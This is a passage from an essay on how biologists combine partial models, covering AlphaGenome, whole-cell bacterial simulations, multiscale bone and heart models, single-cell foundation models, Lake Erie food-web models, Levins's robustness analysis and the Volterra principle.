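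In the 2025 version of the paper, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best other program in 24 of 26 tests of predicting what mutations do. One test was to predict whether common variants linked to differences in gene expression between people raise or lower expression. When Avsec and colleagues counted only predictions made with enough confidence to be right 90 percent of the time, AlphaGenome covered 41 percent of the variants, a large improvement on the 19 percent covered by an earlier program, Borzoi, but still less than half.

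Predicting how a gene's expression differs from one person to another is harder, because people differ at many positions at once. In 2023, two separate studies, one by Alexander Sasse and colleagues and the other by Connie Huang and colleagues, found that earlier programs often got the direction of these differences wrong, though they predicted well which genes are more active than others. When Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome, it said that it had not designed or validated the program for personal genomes, and that the effects of enhancers more than 100,000 letters from their gene were still hard to predict.

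The fold-change formula helps show what such programs leave out. Expression depends on E, which comes from the DNA near the gene, and on R, the number of regulatory proteins in the cell. AlphaGenome takes sequence as its input, so it can estimate the effect of changing something like E. But the cell type in which the training data were collected implicitly fixes the amounts of regulatory proteins, so a user cannot double one of them. AlphaGenome also predicts averages over many cells, and it omits the bursts that a stochastic model describes and the changes over time in a rate equation.

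The same gap appears with knockouts. If a researcher deletes the gene for a regulatory protein on one chromosome, the million letters around a target gene on another chromosome stay the same, so AlphaGenome would predict no effect on the target, whether or not the real network compensates. To predict the result, the researcher would have to combine AlphaGenome with a model of how the genes regulate one another and check that the altered cell still resembles the cells that supplied the training data.

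## Whole-cell and multi-scale models

A model of a single gene takes the rest of the cell as given, including the cell's energy supply and growth rate. Whole-cell models calculate those quantities too. Modelers build whole-cell models by combining many partial models, called submodels, in one simulation.

### Running 28 submodels together

The first whole-cell model to include every gene with a known function represents *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) divided the cell's functions into 28 processes and modeled each with the mathematics that suited it. They explain that differential equations need many reaction rates that nobody had measured, while methods that need fewer measurements, such as Boolean networks, make assumptions that hold for some processes and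 fail for others.

The modelers used flux balance analysis for metabolism. In this method, a modeler lists the chemical reactions and assumes that the cell makes each intermediate substance as fast as it uses it. Many combinations of reaction rates satisfy this condition, and the program usually picks the one that gives the fastest growth. They modeled RNA breakdown as a random process. If a cell has 300 mRNA molecules that last five minutes on average, one breaks down per second on average, but in any particular second there may be none or three.

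The first of these submodels produces steady rates and the second produces whole numbers of molecules at random moments, so neither can simply become part of the other. Karr and colleagues linked all 28 through 16 state variables, which together describe the whole simulated cell. They include the number of each kind of molecule, the state of the chromosome, and the cell's mass and shape. For every second of the cell's life, the program goes through the same loop:

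1. It divides the shared molecules among the submodels that need them.
2. It runs each submodel separately, using the values from the end of the previous second.
3. It updates the state variables with the results.

The loop repeats thousands of times, until the cell divides.

This procedure depends on the assumption that the processes hardly affect one another within a second. This is an interface assumption, meaning an assumption built into one model about the quantities it shares with another. It is reasonable for an mRNA molecule that lasts for minutes, but riskier for a small molecule that many processes use up quickly.

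### Dividing the ATP

ATP is such a molecule, since it supplies the energy for most of a cell's work. Suppose a simulated cell has 100 ATP molecules, and the submodels for protein synthesis and DNA replication each claim 60 of them for the next second. If both see 100 and take 60, the cell ends the second with −20 molecules. The program needs a rule for dividing them, and the rule affects the result. If adding an amino acid to a protein costs 4 ATP, three simple rules give the following outcomes:

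| Rule | ATP for protein synthesis | ATP for replication | Amino acids added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein synthesis first | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| In proportion to claims | 50 | 50 | 12 |
| Replication first | 40 | 60 | 10 |

Suppose the replication and protein synthesis submodels each claim 60 molecules from a pool of 100. The cell makes 50 percent more protein if protein synthesis draws first than if replication does, although the submodels are identical in both cases. Sharing the molecules in proportion to the claims gives each process 50, but this split depends on how the programmers estimated each submodel's needs. If the replication submodel's programmer had estimated generously and it claimed 120, it would get 67 molecules and leave 33 for protein synthesis. Under proportional sharing, a process that needs 60 molecules at once would also never run if the same shortage recurred every second.

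A shorter time step makes the rule matter less. With steps of a tenth of a second, each submodel takes 6 molecules at a time. After eight steps, each has taken 48 and 4 molecules are left. If protein synthesis has priority, it gets those 4, and the split is 52 to 48 instead of the 60 to 40 produced by the one-second step. However, the simulation needs ten times as many steps.

The rule that divides ATP between the two submodels stands in for competition among enzymes. In a real cell, ATP molecules drift until they meet an enzyme, and each process gets a share that depends on how many enzymes it has and how tightly they bind ATP. The rule belongs to neither submodel, so testing each submodel separately will not reveal an error in the rule.

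### Results and failures of the first model

Karr and colleagues took more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications. Some of the measurements contradicted each other. For example, the measured amount of DNA per cell was less than a third of the mass of the bacterium's chromosome. The team had to resolve such conflicts before the submodels could run together.

The simulated cells doubled at the observed rate and had the right chemical composition, but the model had been built using those data. The independent tests were less demanding. They compared predicted concentrations of small molecules with those in *E. coli*, a different species, and allowed a wide margin, a factor of ten. The predictions fell within that margin for every molecule in one data set and for 70 percent in another.

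The model's most interesting result came from the links between submodels. The time before DNA replication began varied by 64 percent between simulated cells and the time replication took by 39 percent, but the length of the whole cell cycle varied by only 9 percent. Cells that started replication late had built up a stock of DNA building blocks, so they copied their DNA faster. No gene in the model controls the length of the cycle in this way. Karr and colleagues presented the effect as a hypothesis. They could not have found it by running the replication submodel with a fixed supply of building blocks.

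The simulated processes together used only 44.3 percent of the energy that experiments indicate the cell produces. Real cells may waste energy or use it for maintenance, but with a gap this large, a shortage of ATP in the simulation need not correspond to one in the bacterium.

Karr and colleagues also deleted each gene in turn and checked whether the simulated cell could still grow and divide. The model agreed with experiments on which genes are essential in 79 percent of cases. Calling every gene essential would be right almost as often, about 73 percent of the time, because 382 of the 525 genes are essential, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* (2021). But the model distinguishes essential from non-essential genes far better than chance, and it shows what goes wrong in the cell when an essential gene is missing.

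Some of the whole-cell model's errors were useful. In the simulation, a cell without the gene *lpdA* died, but experimenters had listed the gene as non-essential. Karr and colleagues measured the real mutant's growth and found it severely impaired. They searched the genome for an enzyme that might compensate for the missing one and found a candidate, Nox, with a similar sequence. In the model, Nox would need only about 5 percent of its maximum capacity to account for the mutant's growth. The growth rates of two other mutants implied new values for the speed of particular enzymes, which were closer to measurements from related species than the model's original values. Macklin, Ahn-Horst and colleagues (2020), in *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation*, report that later experiments confirmed some of the model's predicted values.

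Adjusting the model in this way is slow. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports that simulating one life cycle takes about a day on one processor core. Varying 1,900 quantities one at a time, with one run each, would take more than five years on one core. The data were also limited, with only 27.5 percent of the parameter values coming from *M. genitalium* itself.

### Checking *E. coli* data against each other

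Macklin and colleagues, from the same laboratory at Stanford, turned to *E. coli* because biologists have measured so much about it. Their model covers 1,214 genes, or 43 percent of those with well-described functions, and all of its more than 19,000 parameter values come from *E. coli*. They used it mainly to test whether decades of published measurements are consistent with one another.

One conflict was that simulated cells using the published values took a median of 125 minutes to double, whereas real cells under the same conditions take 44. To find the cause, Macklin and colleagues ran 20,000 short simulations, multiplying or dividing a random tenth of the parameters by five in each, and then identified the parameters that most affected growth. The results pointed mainly to RNA polymerase and the ribosomes, which make proteins. The simulated cells reached the right doubling time only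 when they made both roughly twice as much polymerase and more of many ribosome parts.

Such a mismatch shows that something in the data is wrong, but not what. Macklin and colleagues changed the rates at which the model's cells copy the polymerase and ribosome genes, partly because measurements of these rates vary between experiments. The corrected model then matched separate counts of ribosomes and polymerases. However, they had chosen which parameters to change partly by checking agreement with these counts, so the match is weaker support than a fresh prediction would have been.

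Another conflict arose in metabolism, where the published speeds of some enzymes were incompatible with the observed growth and reaction rates. Macklin and colleagues suspected eight enzymes, so they tried all 256 combinations of keeping and dropping the limits that these speeds set. Every combination that fitted well dropped the limits on the same four enzymes. One of these was NADH dehydrogenase, which sits in the cell membrane and is hard to study in isolation. A newer measurement, which they had not used in the model, put its speed about 23 times higher than earlier ones had, much closer to what the model required.

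Their best test concerned how long proteins last. Biologists often estimate this with the N-end rule, which predicts from one end of a protein's amino acid sequence whether its half-life is short, about 2 minutes, or long, about 10 hours. In steadily growing cells, production of a protein has to balance losses from breakdown and from dilution as the cell grows:

production = number of molecules × ln 2 × (1/half-life + 1/doubling time)

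In cells that double every 44 minutes, a protein with a half-life of 10 hours is about 21 times as abundant as one produced at the same rate with a half-life of 2 minutes. Biologists who know a protein's production rate and abundance can therefore tell when the rule must give the wrong half-life. For about 15 percent of proteins, production and loss differed by more than a factor of ten. Macklin and colleagues chose six of these and predicted that three would have longer half-lives than the rule implies and three would have shorter ones. Their subsequent measurements confirmed all six predictions.

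The same reasoning explained a puzzle about CdsA, a protein that *E. coli* needs to make its membrane. The rule gave CdsA a half-life of 2 minutes, so many simulated cells ran out of it and could not make enough membrane. An experiment suggested that CdsA lasts about 10 hours.

But some strange results were not errors. More than half of the simulated genes made an mRNA less than once per cell cycle, and the products of 23 essential genes were sometimes absent from a cell. One of these products is an enzyme needed to make folates, a group of vitamins. When the enzyme disappeared, the simulated cell lived on its stock of one folate, which it quickly replenished once the enzyme returned. A protein may therefore be "essential" because a cell's descendants cannot do without it indefinitely, even if a particular cell can manage without it for a while.

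This work resembles joint refinement of protein structures, except that measurements of enzyme speeds and of mRNA have no common units, and a conflict between them shows up only through a model of the cell. This is a strong argument for Mitchell's claim that partial models can correct one another. But because the comparison depends on the connecting model, an error in that model can look like an error in the data.

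### A minimal cell in space and time

Researchers have since built models of an even simpler organism, JCVI-syn3A. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* describes it as a bacterium with a synthetic genome of 493 genes and 543,000 DNA letters. In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) present a whole-cell model that tracks its chemistry over a full cell cycle. The model's successor also tracks how molecules move in three dimensions while the cell grows and divides.

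The new model again combines several kinds of mathematics, according to Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell*. It uses differential equations for metabolism, random reactions for copying genes into RNA, and random reactions with positions in space for making proteins and breaking down RNA. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, report that the model reproduces the measured doubling time, mRNA half-lives and number of ribosomes. They used microscope images to constrain the cell's growth, so its changing shape is partly an input. As in the *M. genitalium* model, the speed of DNA replication depends on the supply of building blocks from metabolism.

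Particle.news' *Researchers Deliver 4D Whole-Cell Simulation That Replicates Minimal Bacterium's Full Life Cycle* reports that simulating one 105-minute cell cycle took six days on two graphics processors, and that the average division time was within about two minutes of that of real cells. Such long run times encourage simplification. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (2026), which examines how the two copies of the chromosome separate, takes the cell's growth from the average of 50 runs of the larger model and assumes that replication always starts after 5 minutes. Two replication complexes working in opposite directions at 100 base pairs per second need about 45 minutes to copy 543,000 base pairs, so replication ends at about 50 minutes. This is enough to study the forces on the chromosome. But the cell's growth affects the chromosome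 without being affected by it, so the model cannot show whether a tangled chromosome would delay cell division.

A more detailed model can also cover less of the cell. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) describes a molecular model of the same bacterium with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules. The model has about half the diameter of a real cell, and so about an eighth of the volume, and it includes only the kinds of small molecule for which the simulation method has suitable parameters.

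Other software makes submodels easier to connect. *Whole-cell modeling of E. coli colonies enables quantification of single-cell heterogeneity* (2023) used one such program, Vivarium, to rebuild the *E. coli* model and add submodels of the bacterium's response to two antibiotics. It then ran many whole-cell models together as a growing colony, making each one a submodel of the colony model.

Vivarium can connect models of many kinds, but this is consistent with Mitchell's claim that no general procedure exists for integration. The software automates only the passing of numbers between submodels at the right times. A modeler still has to decide which quantities the submodels share, how to divide scarce ones, and which measurement to distrust when two conflict. In both Stanford models, these decisions required detailed knowledge of the particular bacterium.

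### Bones and the middle scale

Whole-cell models build up a cell from its molecules. In *Steel and bone*, the philosophers Batterman and Green argue that working upward from the smallest parts usually fails for materials that behave differently at different scales, and they recommend starting at a middle scale instead.

Bone has a dense outer shell (cortical bone) and a spongy interior of thin struts (trabecular bone). At the nanometer scale, bone consists of mineral crystals, the protein collagen, and water. A model at that scale does not include the struts, yet their arrangement strongly affects whether a bone breaks. The struts become thinner and sparser with age. Batterman and Green report that much of the increase in fracture risk with age is independent of changes in bone density.

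The same materials in the same proportions can produce different stiffnesses, depending on how they are arranged relative to the force. For example, a block might have equal layers of a stiff material, with a stiffness of 20, and a soft one, with a stiffness of 1. Pulling along the layers stretches both materials equally, so the block's stiffness is the average, 10.5. Pulling across the layers mostly stretches the soft ones, so the stiffness is 2/(1/20 + 1/1), or about 1.9. Engineers therefore look for a sample just large enough to be typical of the material's structure, calculate how it responds to forces, and use the result in a model of the whole object.

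Deulofeu and Suárez use bone to support their claim that finer detail can hinder an explanation. They maintain that nanoscale models give the same bone density for young and old people, and for people with and without osteoporosis.

Their conclusion is stronger than the case they cite supports. Batterman and Green agree that molecular detail is often irrelevant, but they also report that links between collagen molecules become denser with age, so bone absorbs less energy before it breaks. Changes in these links can also alter a crack's path. Nanoscale density may not distinguish healthy from osteoporotic bone, even though other features at that scale affect fractures.

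The model of the human thighbone that Batterman and Green discuss is a good example of integration. Luca Cristofolini, Marco Viceconti and colleagues proposed it in 2008, writing that the risk of a fracture in coming years "cannot be addressed at a single scale". The central component is a model of the whole bone, built from patients' scans. A model of the body, with 9 segments and 84 muscles, supplies the forces on the bone during movement. A model of bone tissue supplies its stiffness and the conditions under which it fails. The researchers also planned a model of cells, to update the bone's structure over a renewal cycle of 197 days.

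Which models are necessary depends largely on the timescale. A bone's structure barely changes during a fall, so a model of the bone and the forces on it may be enough to predict whether it breaks. Over ten years, cells rebuild the bone in response to how the person moves, and a model that leaves out the cells will get the structure wrong. Deulofeu and Suárez are right about predicting a break during a fall, but how the bone changes over years is closer to what a doctor treating osteoporosis wants to know.

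### Hearts and joint validation

In the heart, small and large scales interact within every beat. Ions flowing through channels in a cell's membrane produce an electrical pulse, the pulse spreads to neighboring cells, and the neighbors' currents in turn affect the first cell. Deulofeu and Suárez mention the heart as a possible exception to their argument. They cite 2012 work by Annamaria Carusi and colleagues, in which modelers hold that an explanation of the heart's electrical activity must include everything from ion flows to the whole organ, and that researchers can validate such a model only by testing all the levels together. Deulofeu and Suárez leave open whether the modelers are right.

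A good reason to test the levels together is that a cell removed from the heart no longer receives current from its neighbors. A model that describes the isolated cell perfectly may therefore be wrong about the same cell in the heart.

Errors in the parts of a model can cancel out, so a test of the whole model can miss them. In simple models of a spreading pulse, its speed is proportional to √(Dk), where D measures how easily current passes between cells and k how quickly each cell responds. A modeler who sets D to double its true value and k to half still gets the right speed. Measuring either quantity on its own would reveal the mistake. Joint testing is necessary where the levels affect each other quickly, but researchers should use it in addition to tests of the parts, not in place of them.

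### Learned models of cells

Some researchers hope to avoid most of this work by training a single neural network on data from many cells. Such a "virtual cell" would be a form of unification, because one model would replace many submodels. The leading candidates are foundation models, which are large networks that learn general patterns from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Users then adapt these models to particular tasks.

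A common test is to predict what happens when researchers disable or activate a gene. To simulate disabling a gene, a user can set its activity to zero in the network's input and see how the predicted activity of other genes changes. This prediction can be wrong because a network trained on undisturbed cells learns what cells with little activity in that gene usually look like, and those cells may differ from others for reasons unrelated to the gene.

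Other networks learn directly from experiments in which researchers have altered genes. One of them, GEARS, learned from two data sets with 1,543 and 1,092 altered genes. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) reports that, on genes whose alteration was not in its training data, GEARS did better than an earlier neural network, a rule that predicts no change, and a simple model that spreads the effect along a map of gene regulation.

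Later comparisons used simple rules that are harder to beat. One is to predict the average response to all the other alterations, whichever gene is involved. This works well if, for example, most alterations put cells under similar stress. *Systema* (2025) tested GEARS, a foundation model called scGPT and another network on ten data sets, and found that simple averages did about as well. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other networks on single and double alterations, and none did better than deliberately simple methods. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple method outperformed the leading networks.

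One of these simple methods is a linear formula. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* (2025) describes it as

predicted activity = G W Pᵀ + b

Each row of G describes in numbers a gene whose activity researchers measure, and each row of P does the same for an altered gene. The method learns the table of weights W from experiments, and b gives a starting level for each measured gene. The formula contains no mechanism, and it can represent one gene taking over from another only as far as the descriptions in G and P already reflect it.

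A network that has learned real gene regulation should have an advantage in predicting the effects of double alterations. In the earlier hypothetical example of two genes, losing A lowers the total supply of a substance from 10 to 9.4, because B compensates, and losing B lowers it to 6. Adding these losses predicts a total of 5.4 for a cell without either gene, but the true total is zero. That the networks did not beat simple methods suggests they had not learned such interactions well, though strong interactions could also have been rare in the test data.

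The 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer benchmarks designed to find measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that the "jury is still out". The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose an alteration changes the activity of three genes by +2, −1 and 0, and the average response to other alterations is zero for each. Predicting the average gives a squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. A network that predicts +5, −2.5 and 0 has a squared error of 9 + 2.25 = 11.25, so it ranks lower on this measure, although it correctly predicts which genes rise and fall and in what proportion.

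The review recommends choosing measures according to the intended use. A biologist looking for drug targets may only need to know which genes respond most strongly, and the network in this example would be the better guide. But it would make a poor submodel in a whole-cell simulation, which needs the actual amounts. Macklin and colleagues' simulated cells grew at about a third of the normal rate when they made too little polymerase and too few ribosomes, even though polymerase production was too low by only about a factor of two.

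## Ecological models and tests across models

Ecologists usually cannot disable one part of a lake or an ocean and measure what happens, as biologists can with bacteria. They still have to combine partial models, because lake and fishery managers need answers about particular bodies of water. Ecologists also build several models of the same system and check whether the results agree.

### Lake Erie

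Mitchell uses Lake Erie as an example of explanatory concrete integration, the most local of her three kinds of integration. In the late 1990s researchers were building a model to predict how invading zebra mussels, falling phosphorus inputs, continued toxic pollution and continued fishing would jointly affect the lake's fish. The effects of these factors overlap. For example, mussels filter algae out of the water and scarce phosphorus slows the algae's growth, so a biologist who finds fewer algae needs a model of both causes to tell how much each contributed.

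The model tracked six nutrient quantities, such as phosphate and silica, and 36 groups of organisms: five of algae, nine of zooplankton (tiny drifting animals), five of bottom-dwelling animals and 17 of fish. Managers need this breadth because nutrients ultimately feed the fish, but an excess causes harmful algal blooms and uses up the oxygen in the water. Sinclair, Fraker and colleagues therefore treat fish yields and water quality in Lake Erie as a single management problem in *Eutrophication, water quality, and fisheries* (2023).

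The modelers could not treat the lake as one well-mixed tank. Mitchell quotes David Culver, who worked on the model, as saying that algae, zooplankton and plankton-eating fish respond nonlinearly to light, temperature and nutrients. Suppose algae grow at a fraction N/(N + 2) of their maximum rate, where N is the concentration of phosphorus. If N is 2 in half the lake and 18 in the other half, the algae grow at 50 percent of their maximum rate in one half and 90 percent in the other, an average of 70 percent. A one-tank model would use the average concentration, 10, and give 83 percent.

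Other researchers have divided Lake Erie into parts. Heath and colleagues (2000), who modeled the base of the food web, stressed that nearshore and offshore communities need separate treatment. *Modeling effects of nutrients and hypoxia on the Lake Erie's central basin* (Zhang, Mason and colleagues, 2023) models the food web of the central basin.

Zhang and colleagues used Ecopath with Ecosim, free general-purpose software for modeling ecosystems, so part of the method clearly transfers to other lakes. The software balances a budget for each group of organisms. If a steady stock of small fish is estimated to produce 100 tons of new growth a year, while predators eat 70 tons and fishing boats take another 40, at least one of the numbers is wrong. But the diets, growth rates, catches and choice of groups are specific to the lake. Mitchell allows that a method of integration might suit a whole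 class of lakes, but expects that most of what is true in a detailed model of one lake will not apply directly to its neighbor.

### Predators and resources

Ecologists can sometimes combine models instead of using a separate one for each lake. They have long debated whether predators control food webs from the top down or nutrients and other resources control them from the bottom up. In 1997 Mathew Leibold and colleagues found evidence for both kinds of control and proposed a model that includes them.

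They also tried to explain why experiments and surveys of lakes gave different results. In a food chain with one kind of alga and one kind of grazer, fertilizing the water makes the algae grow faster, but the grazers multiply and eat the surplus, so the amount of algae hardly changes. Short experiments fit models like this, with a fixed set of species, whereas comparisons between lakes fit models in which species come and go. Over years, algae that are hard to eat can replace edible ones in a fertile lake, and then both algae and grazers can increase.

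Mitchell calls this synthesis a local theoretical unification. Leibold and colleagues accepted that it might describe only one part of a larger food web. It predicts the direction of change in many lakes, but not the exact amounts, whereas the Lake Erie model deals with particular fish in one lake.

### Levins's trade-off

Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that modelers have to simplify, and that no manageable model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. A complete model of a community of species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to obtain. The computers of the time could not have solved the equations, and nobody would have understood the solution.

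Levins described three strategies for building models. Many fisheries biologists give up generality to make precise predictions about a particular stock. Physicists who move into ecology tend to give up realism and hope the errors in their simple equations will cancel out. Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. They assumed only that a curve rises or falls, and predicted, for example, that species in one kind of environment would be less specialized than those in another.

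Computers have since removed one of these obstacles, as the whole-cell models show. But somebody still has to measure the quantities in such a model, and its size makes it hard to understand.

In 1993 Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober challenged the trade-off with examples in which an added variable improves a model in all three respects. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied this. A poor model can improve in every respect, but once a model is good, a large gain in one usually brings some loss in another. He added that extra detail can even reduce realism. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is vague but realistic. Replacing "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium alone seriously misrepresents what plants need, because it leaves out nitrogen and phosphorus.

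### Robustness analysis

The results of even a deliberately simple model may depend on its idealizations. Levins therefore proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models led to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". This method is now called robustness analysis.

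One of Levins's robust theorems is that unpredictable environments favor species that can live in varied conditions. Suppose a specialist's population triples in wet conditions but shrinks to a tenth in dry ones, while a generalist's grows by 10 percent in both. If half of every individual's surroundings are wet and half are dry, the specialist's population grows by an average factor of 1.55 and outgrows the generalist's, which grows by a factor of 1.1. If wet and dry years alternate, the specialist's population changes by a factor of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 every two years and the generalist's by 1.21, so the generalist wins. Levins derived the theorem from a model with two habitats, another with a continuous range of conditions and a third that included genes.

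He also gave an example of a result that fails the test. Ecologists had derived from the standard equation for limited growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, that species with a higher growth rate r have smaller populations on average. The result depends on an accident of the equation, in which a higher r also makes the population fall faster when it exceeds K. Adding predators that remove a share p of the population per unit of time can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), so with K = 100 and p = 0.2, it settles at 50 if r is 0.4 and at 75 if r is 0.8.

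### The Volterra principle

The best-known example of a robust theorem began with fish. Fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and predators such as sharks became more common relative to their prey. When fishing resumed after the war, their share fell again. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained the pattern with a model that Alfred Lotka had proposed independently. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators:

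dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Prey multiply at rate r, and predators die at rate m. Each predator catches prey at rate a, and each prey eaten produces b new predators. The two populations are in balance when there are P = r/a predators and V = m/(ba) prey. With r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.4, there are 8 prey and 10 predators. If fishing boats remove both species at a rate of 0.2, prey multiply at only 0.8 and predators disappear at 0.6. Fishing both species therefore increases the number of prey at balance from 8 to 12 and reduces the number of predators from 10 to 8.

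This happens because each species' balance depends on the other. Predator numbers hold steady only if there is enough prey for predator births to replace deaths, so a higher predator death rate requires more prey. Predators must eat exactly the surplus prey for prey numbers to hold steady, so a smaller surplus supports fewer predators. Removing only predators would give 12 prey and 10 predators, and removing only prey would give 8 of each.

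In Volterra's model the populations cycle around the equilibrium without settling there, but their averages over a cycle equal the equilibrium values. Predators grow at a rate of baV − m per head. Since their number is the same after each cycle, this rate averages zero, so the prey population V averages m/(ba). *Uniqueness of coexistence states in diffusive predator-prey models* (2026) quotes Volterra's statement of the principle, which requires that people remove both species uniformly and in proportion to their numbers.

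One idealization is that prey without predators would multiply forever. A modeler can remove it by replacing rV with rV(1 − V/K), where K is the number of prey that the sea can support. With K = 40, the populations balance at 8 prey and 8 predators before fishing, and at 12 prey and 5 predators with fishing, so the principle still holds. But if K is only 9, the sea can't support the 12 prey that the predators need when there is fishing. The predators die out and the prey settle at 7.2, fewer than the 8 before fishing.

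Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three ways to test such a result. A modeler can change the numbers in a model (parameter robustness), change its causal structure, for example by letting predators get full (structural robustness), or use a different kind of mathematics (representational robustness). For the last test, they simulated individual animals. They concluded that the Volterra principle passes all three.

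### Where the principle fails

In *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, Räz (2017) proved a version of the principle for a family of models. The proof assumes that prey do not breed faster per head as they become more numerous, and that each predator catches more when there are more prey. It also assumes that predators and prey can coexist before and after the removal, which rules out the case of K = 9. Räz proved only that predators decline relative to prey, so predators could still become more numerous if prey increase by a larger proportion.

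Räz also found that Weisberg and Reisman had stated the principle too broadly. They claimed that, other things being equal, it holds whenever more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. But suppose prey breed better in large groups, multiplying at a rate of 1 when there are 8 and 2 when there are 12. In the earlier example, fishing would then move the balance from 8 prey and 10 predators to 12 prey and (2 − 0.2)/0.1 = 18 predators.

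That balance is unstable, so real populations would not stay near it. Räz argues that the principle can also fail at a stable balance. But in this family of models, it fails there only when the removal is large. At a stable balance, any small increase in prey reduces the number of predators that would hold the prey steady, so a small removal always leaves more prey and fewer predators.

Outside this family the principle can fail. Ninomiya and Weinberger (2003), in *Pest control may make the pest population explode*, changed the equations so that some predation benefits the prey when prey are abundant and predators scarce, much as pruning benefits a plant. Without pest control, the predators always die out and the prey settle at a fixed level. If pest control raises the predators' death rate even slightly, then from some starting numbers both populations become infinite in a finite time. No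 real population can do this, and Ninomiya and Weinberger present the model as a cautionary example, but it shows that the principle depends on exactly how predators affect the growth of their prey.

Other exceptions are more realistic. El Khateeb, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of a Harvested Predator-Prey Model with a Generalized Holling Type III*, modeled prey that defend themselves in groups. Removing prey alone reduces the number of predators in Volterra's model, but in theirs, removing a moderate number of prey weakens the group's defense and can allow a rare predator to establish itself. Removing too many leaves the predator without enough food. The review *Effects of life history and individual development on community dynamics* describes models with separate juveniles and adults in which a species' total mass can rise when more of its members die, because the survivors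 then use more of their food for growth and reproduction and less for staying alive.

Boyce, Carpentier and Linnell (2025), in *Coexisting with large carnivores based on the Volterra principle*, recommend the principle to wildlife managers but know of few field tests for or against it. After farmers sprayed the insecticide DDT, an insect pest, cottony cushion scale, increased and the ladybirds that eat it declined. In Alberta, hunters kill both elk and wolves, and elk have increased since wolves returned more than 30 years ago. The elk increase fits the principle, but elk can also increase for other reasons, such as mild winters. Boyce and colleagues also warn that the principle may fail where animals migrate or predators have other prey. The statistician Egon Pearson disputed the original fishing statistics in 1927.

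### Is agreement evidence?

Orzack and Sober also objected to robustness analysis itself. If every model in a set is idealized, they may all agree on something false. Their agreement would guarantee a true result only if at least one model represented the real system correctly, and modelers rarely know that one does.

According to Räz, Levins answered in 1993 that the method was meant to show how far a result extends, not to replace observation. But in the same reply Levins repeated that a conclusion is more reliable when several models jointly support it. Both statements can be true if observations already give the models some support.

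Weisberg gave a fuller answer in 2006. Modelers first look for a result that several models share, and then for the common structure that produces it. They interpret this structure biologically and check how much the models can change before the result disappears. They learn that if a real system has the common structure, and nothing else interferes, it will show the result. Weisberg argued that ecologists already have good reason to think that equations of this kind can represent populations. He called this support low-level confirmation. Ecologists still have to observe a particular sea to find out whether it has the structure.

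This seems right, but it means that much of the objection is right too, because the evidence comes from observing populations and not from agreement between models. Lehtinen (2016), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, adds that the evidence can be indirect. Orzack and Sober are right if only direct tests of the result count, but a model usually has other results too. Observations that confirm those other results support the model's core assumptions, and robustness analysis may show that the disputed result follows from the same assumptions.

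Philosophers still disagree about how much weight to give agreement among models. Dethier argued in 2022 that agreement among suitably varied models is evidence in the same way as agreement among suitably varied experiments. Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!* (2012), warned that robustness analysis may have little or no value for evaluating models. According to Räz, they argue that its value depends on how credible the whole family of models is.

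In practice, the answer depends on what the models share. Räz's proof shows that the three sets of equations in Weisberg's 2006 analysis are special cases of one general model, so their agreement is close to a single result derived three times. Their agreement does show that the principle doesn't depend on unlimited prey growth or insatiable predators. But none of the three includes migration, or predators that get in each other's way when hunting. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether the principle holds in a sea where sharks migrate, and an ecologist would need a model with migration, or data, to find out. Weisberg and Reisman's simulations of individual animals add more variety, but they too include only predators and prey.

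### Pooling ecosystem models

Fisheries managers usually need numbers as well as directions of change, and different models of the same sea give different numbers. Modelers can run several separately built models, called a model ensemble, and pool the results. Epidemiologists do the same with outbreak forecasts. The simplest method is averaging, in which one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

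Averaging does not remove an error that all the models share. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with a typical size of 3 and an independent part with a typical size of 4. The typical error of the average of n models is then

√(3² + 4²/n)

The typical error of the models' average is 5 with one model, 3.6 with four and 3.2 with sixteen. It never falls below 3, the error that all the models share. The differences between the models reflect only the independent part of their errors. A manager who looked at the spread of sixteen models would therefore expect their average to be off by about 4/√16 = 1, less than a third of its typical error.

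Michael Spence and colleagues developed a statistical method for estimating the shared error by comparing the models with observations, in *A general framework for combining ecosystem models* (2018). They describe each model's output as the true value plus an error common to all the models and an error specific to that model. Suppose three models put a fish stock at 90, 100 and 110 thousand tons in a year when an accurate survey finds 80 thousand. The models differ from their average by at most 10 thousand tons, but that average is 20 thousand tons too high. The method uses such comparisons to estimate both kinds of error and includes them in the uncertainty of its predictions. It can also combine models that cover different species or periods.

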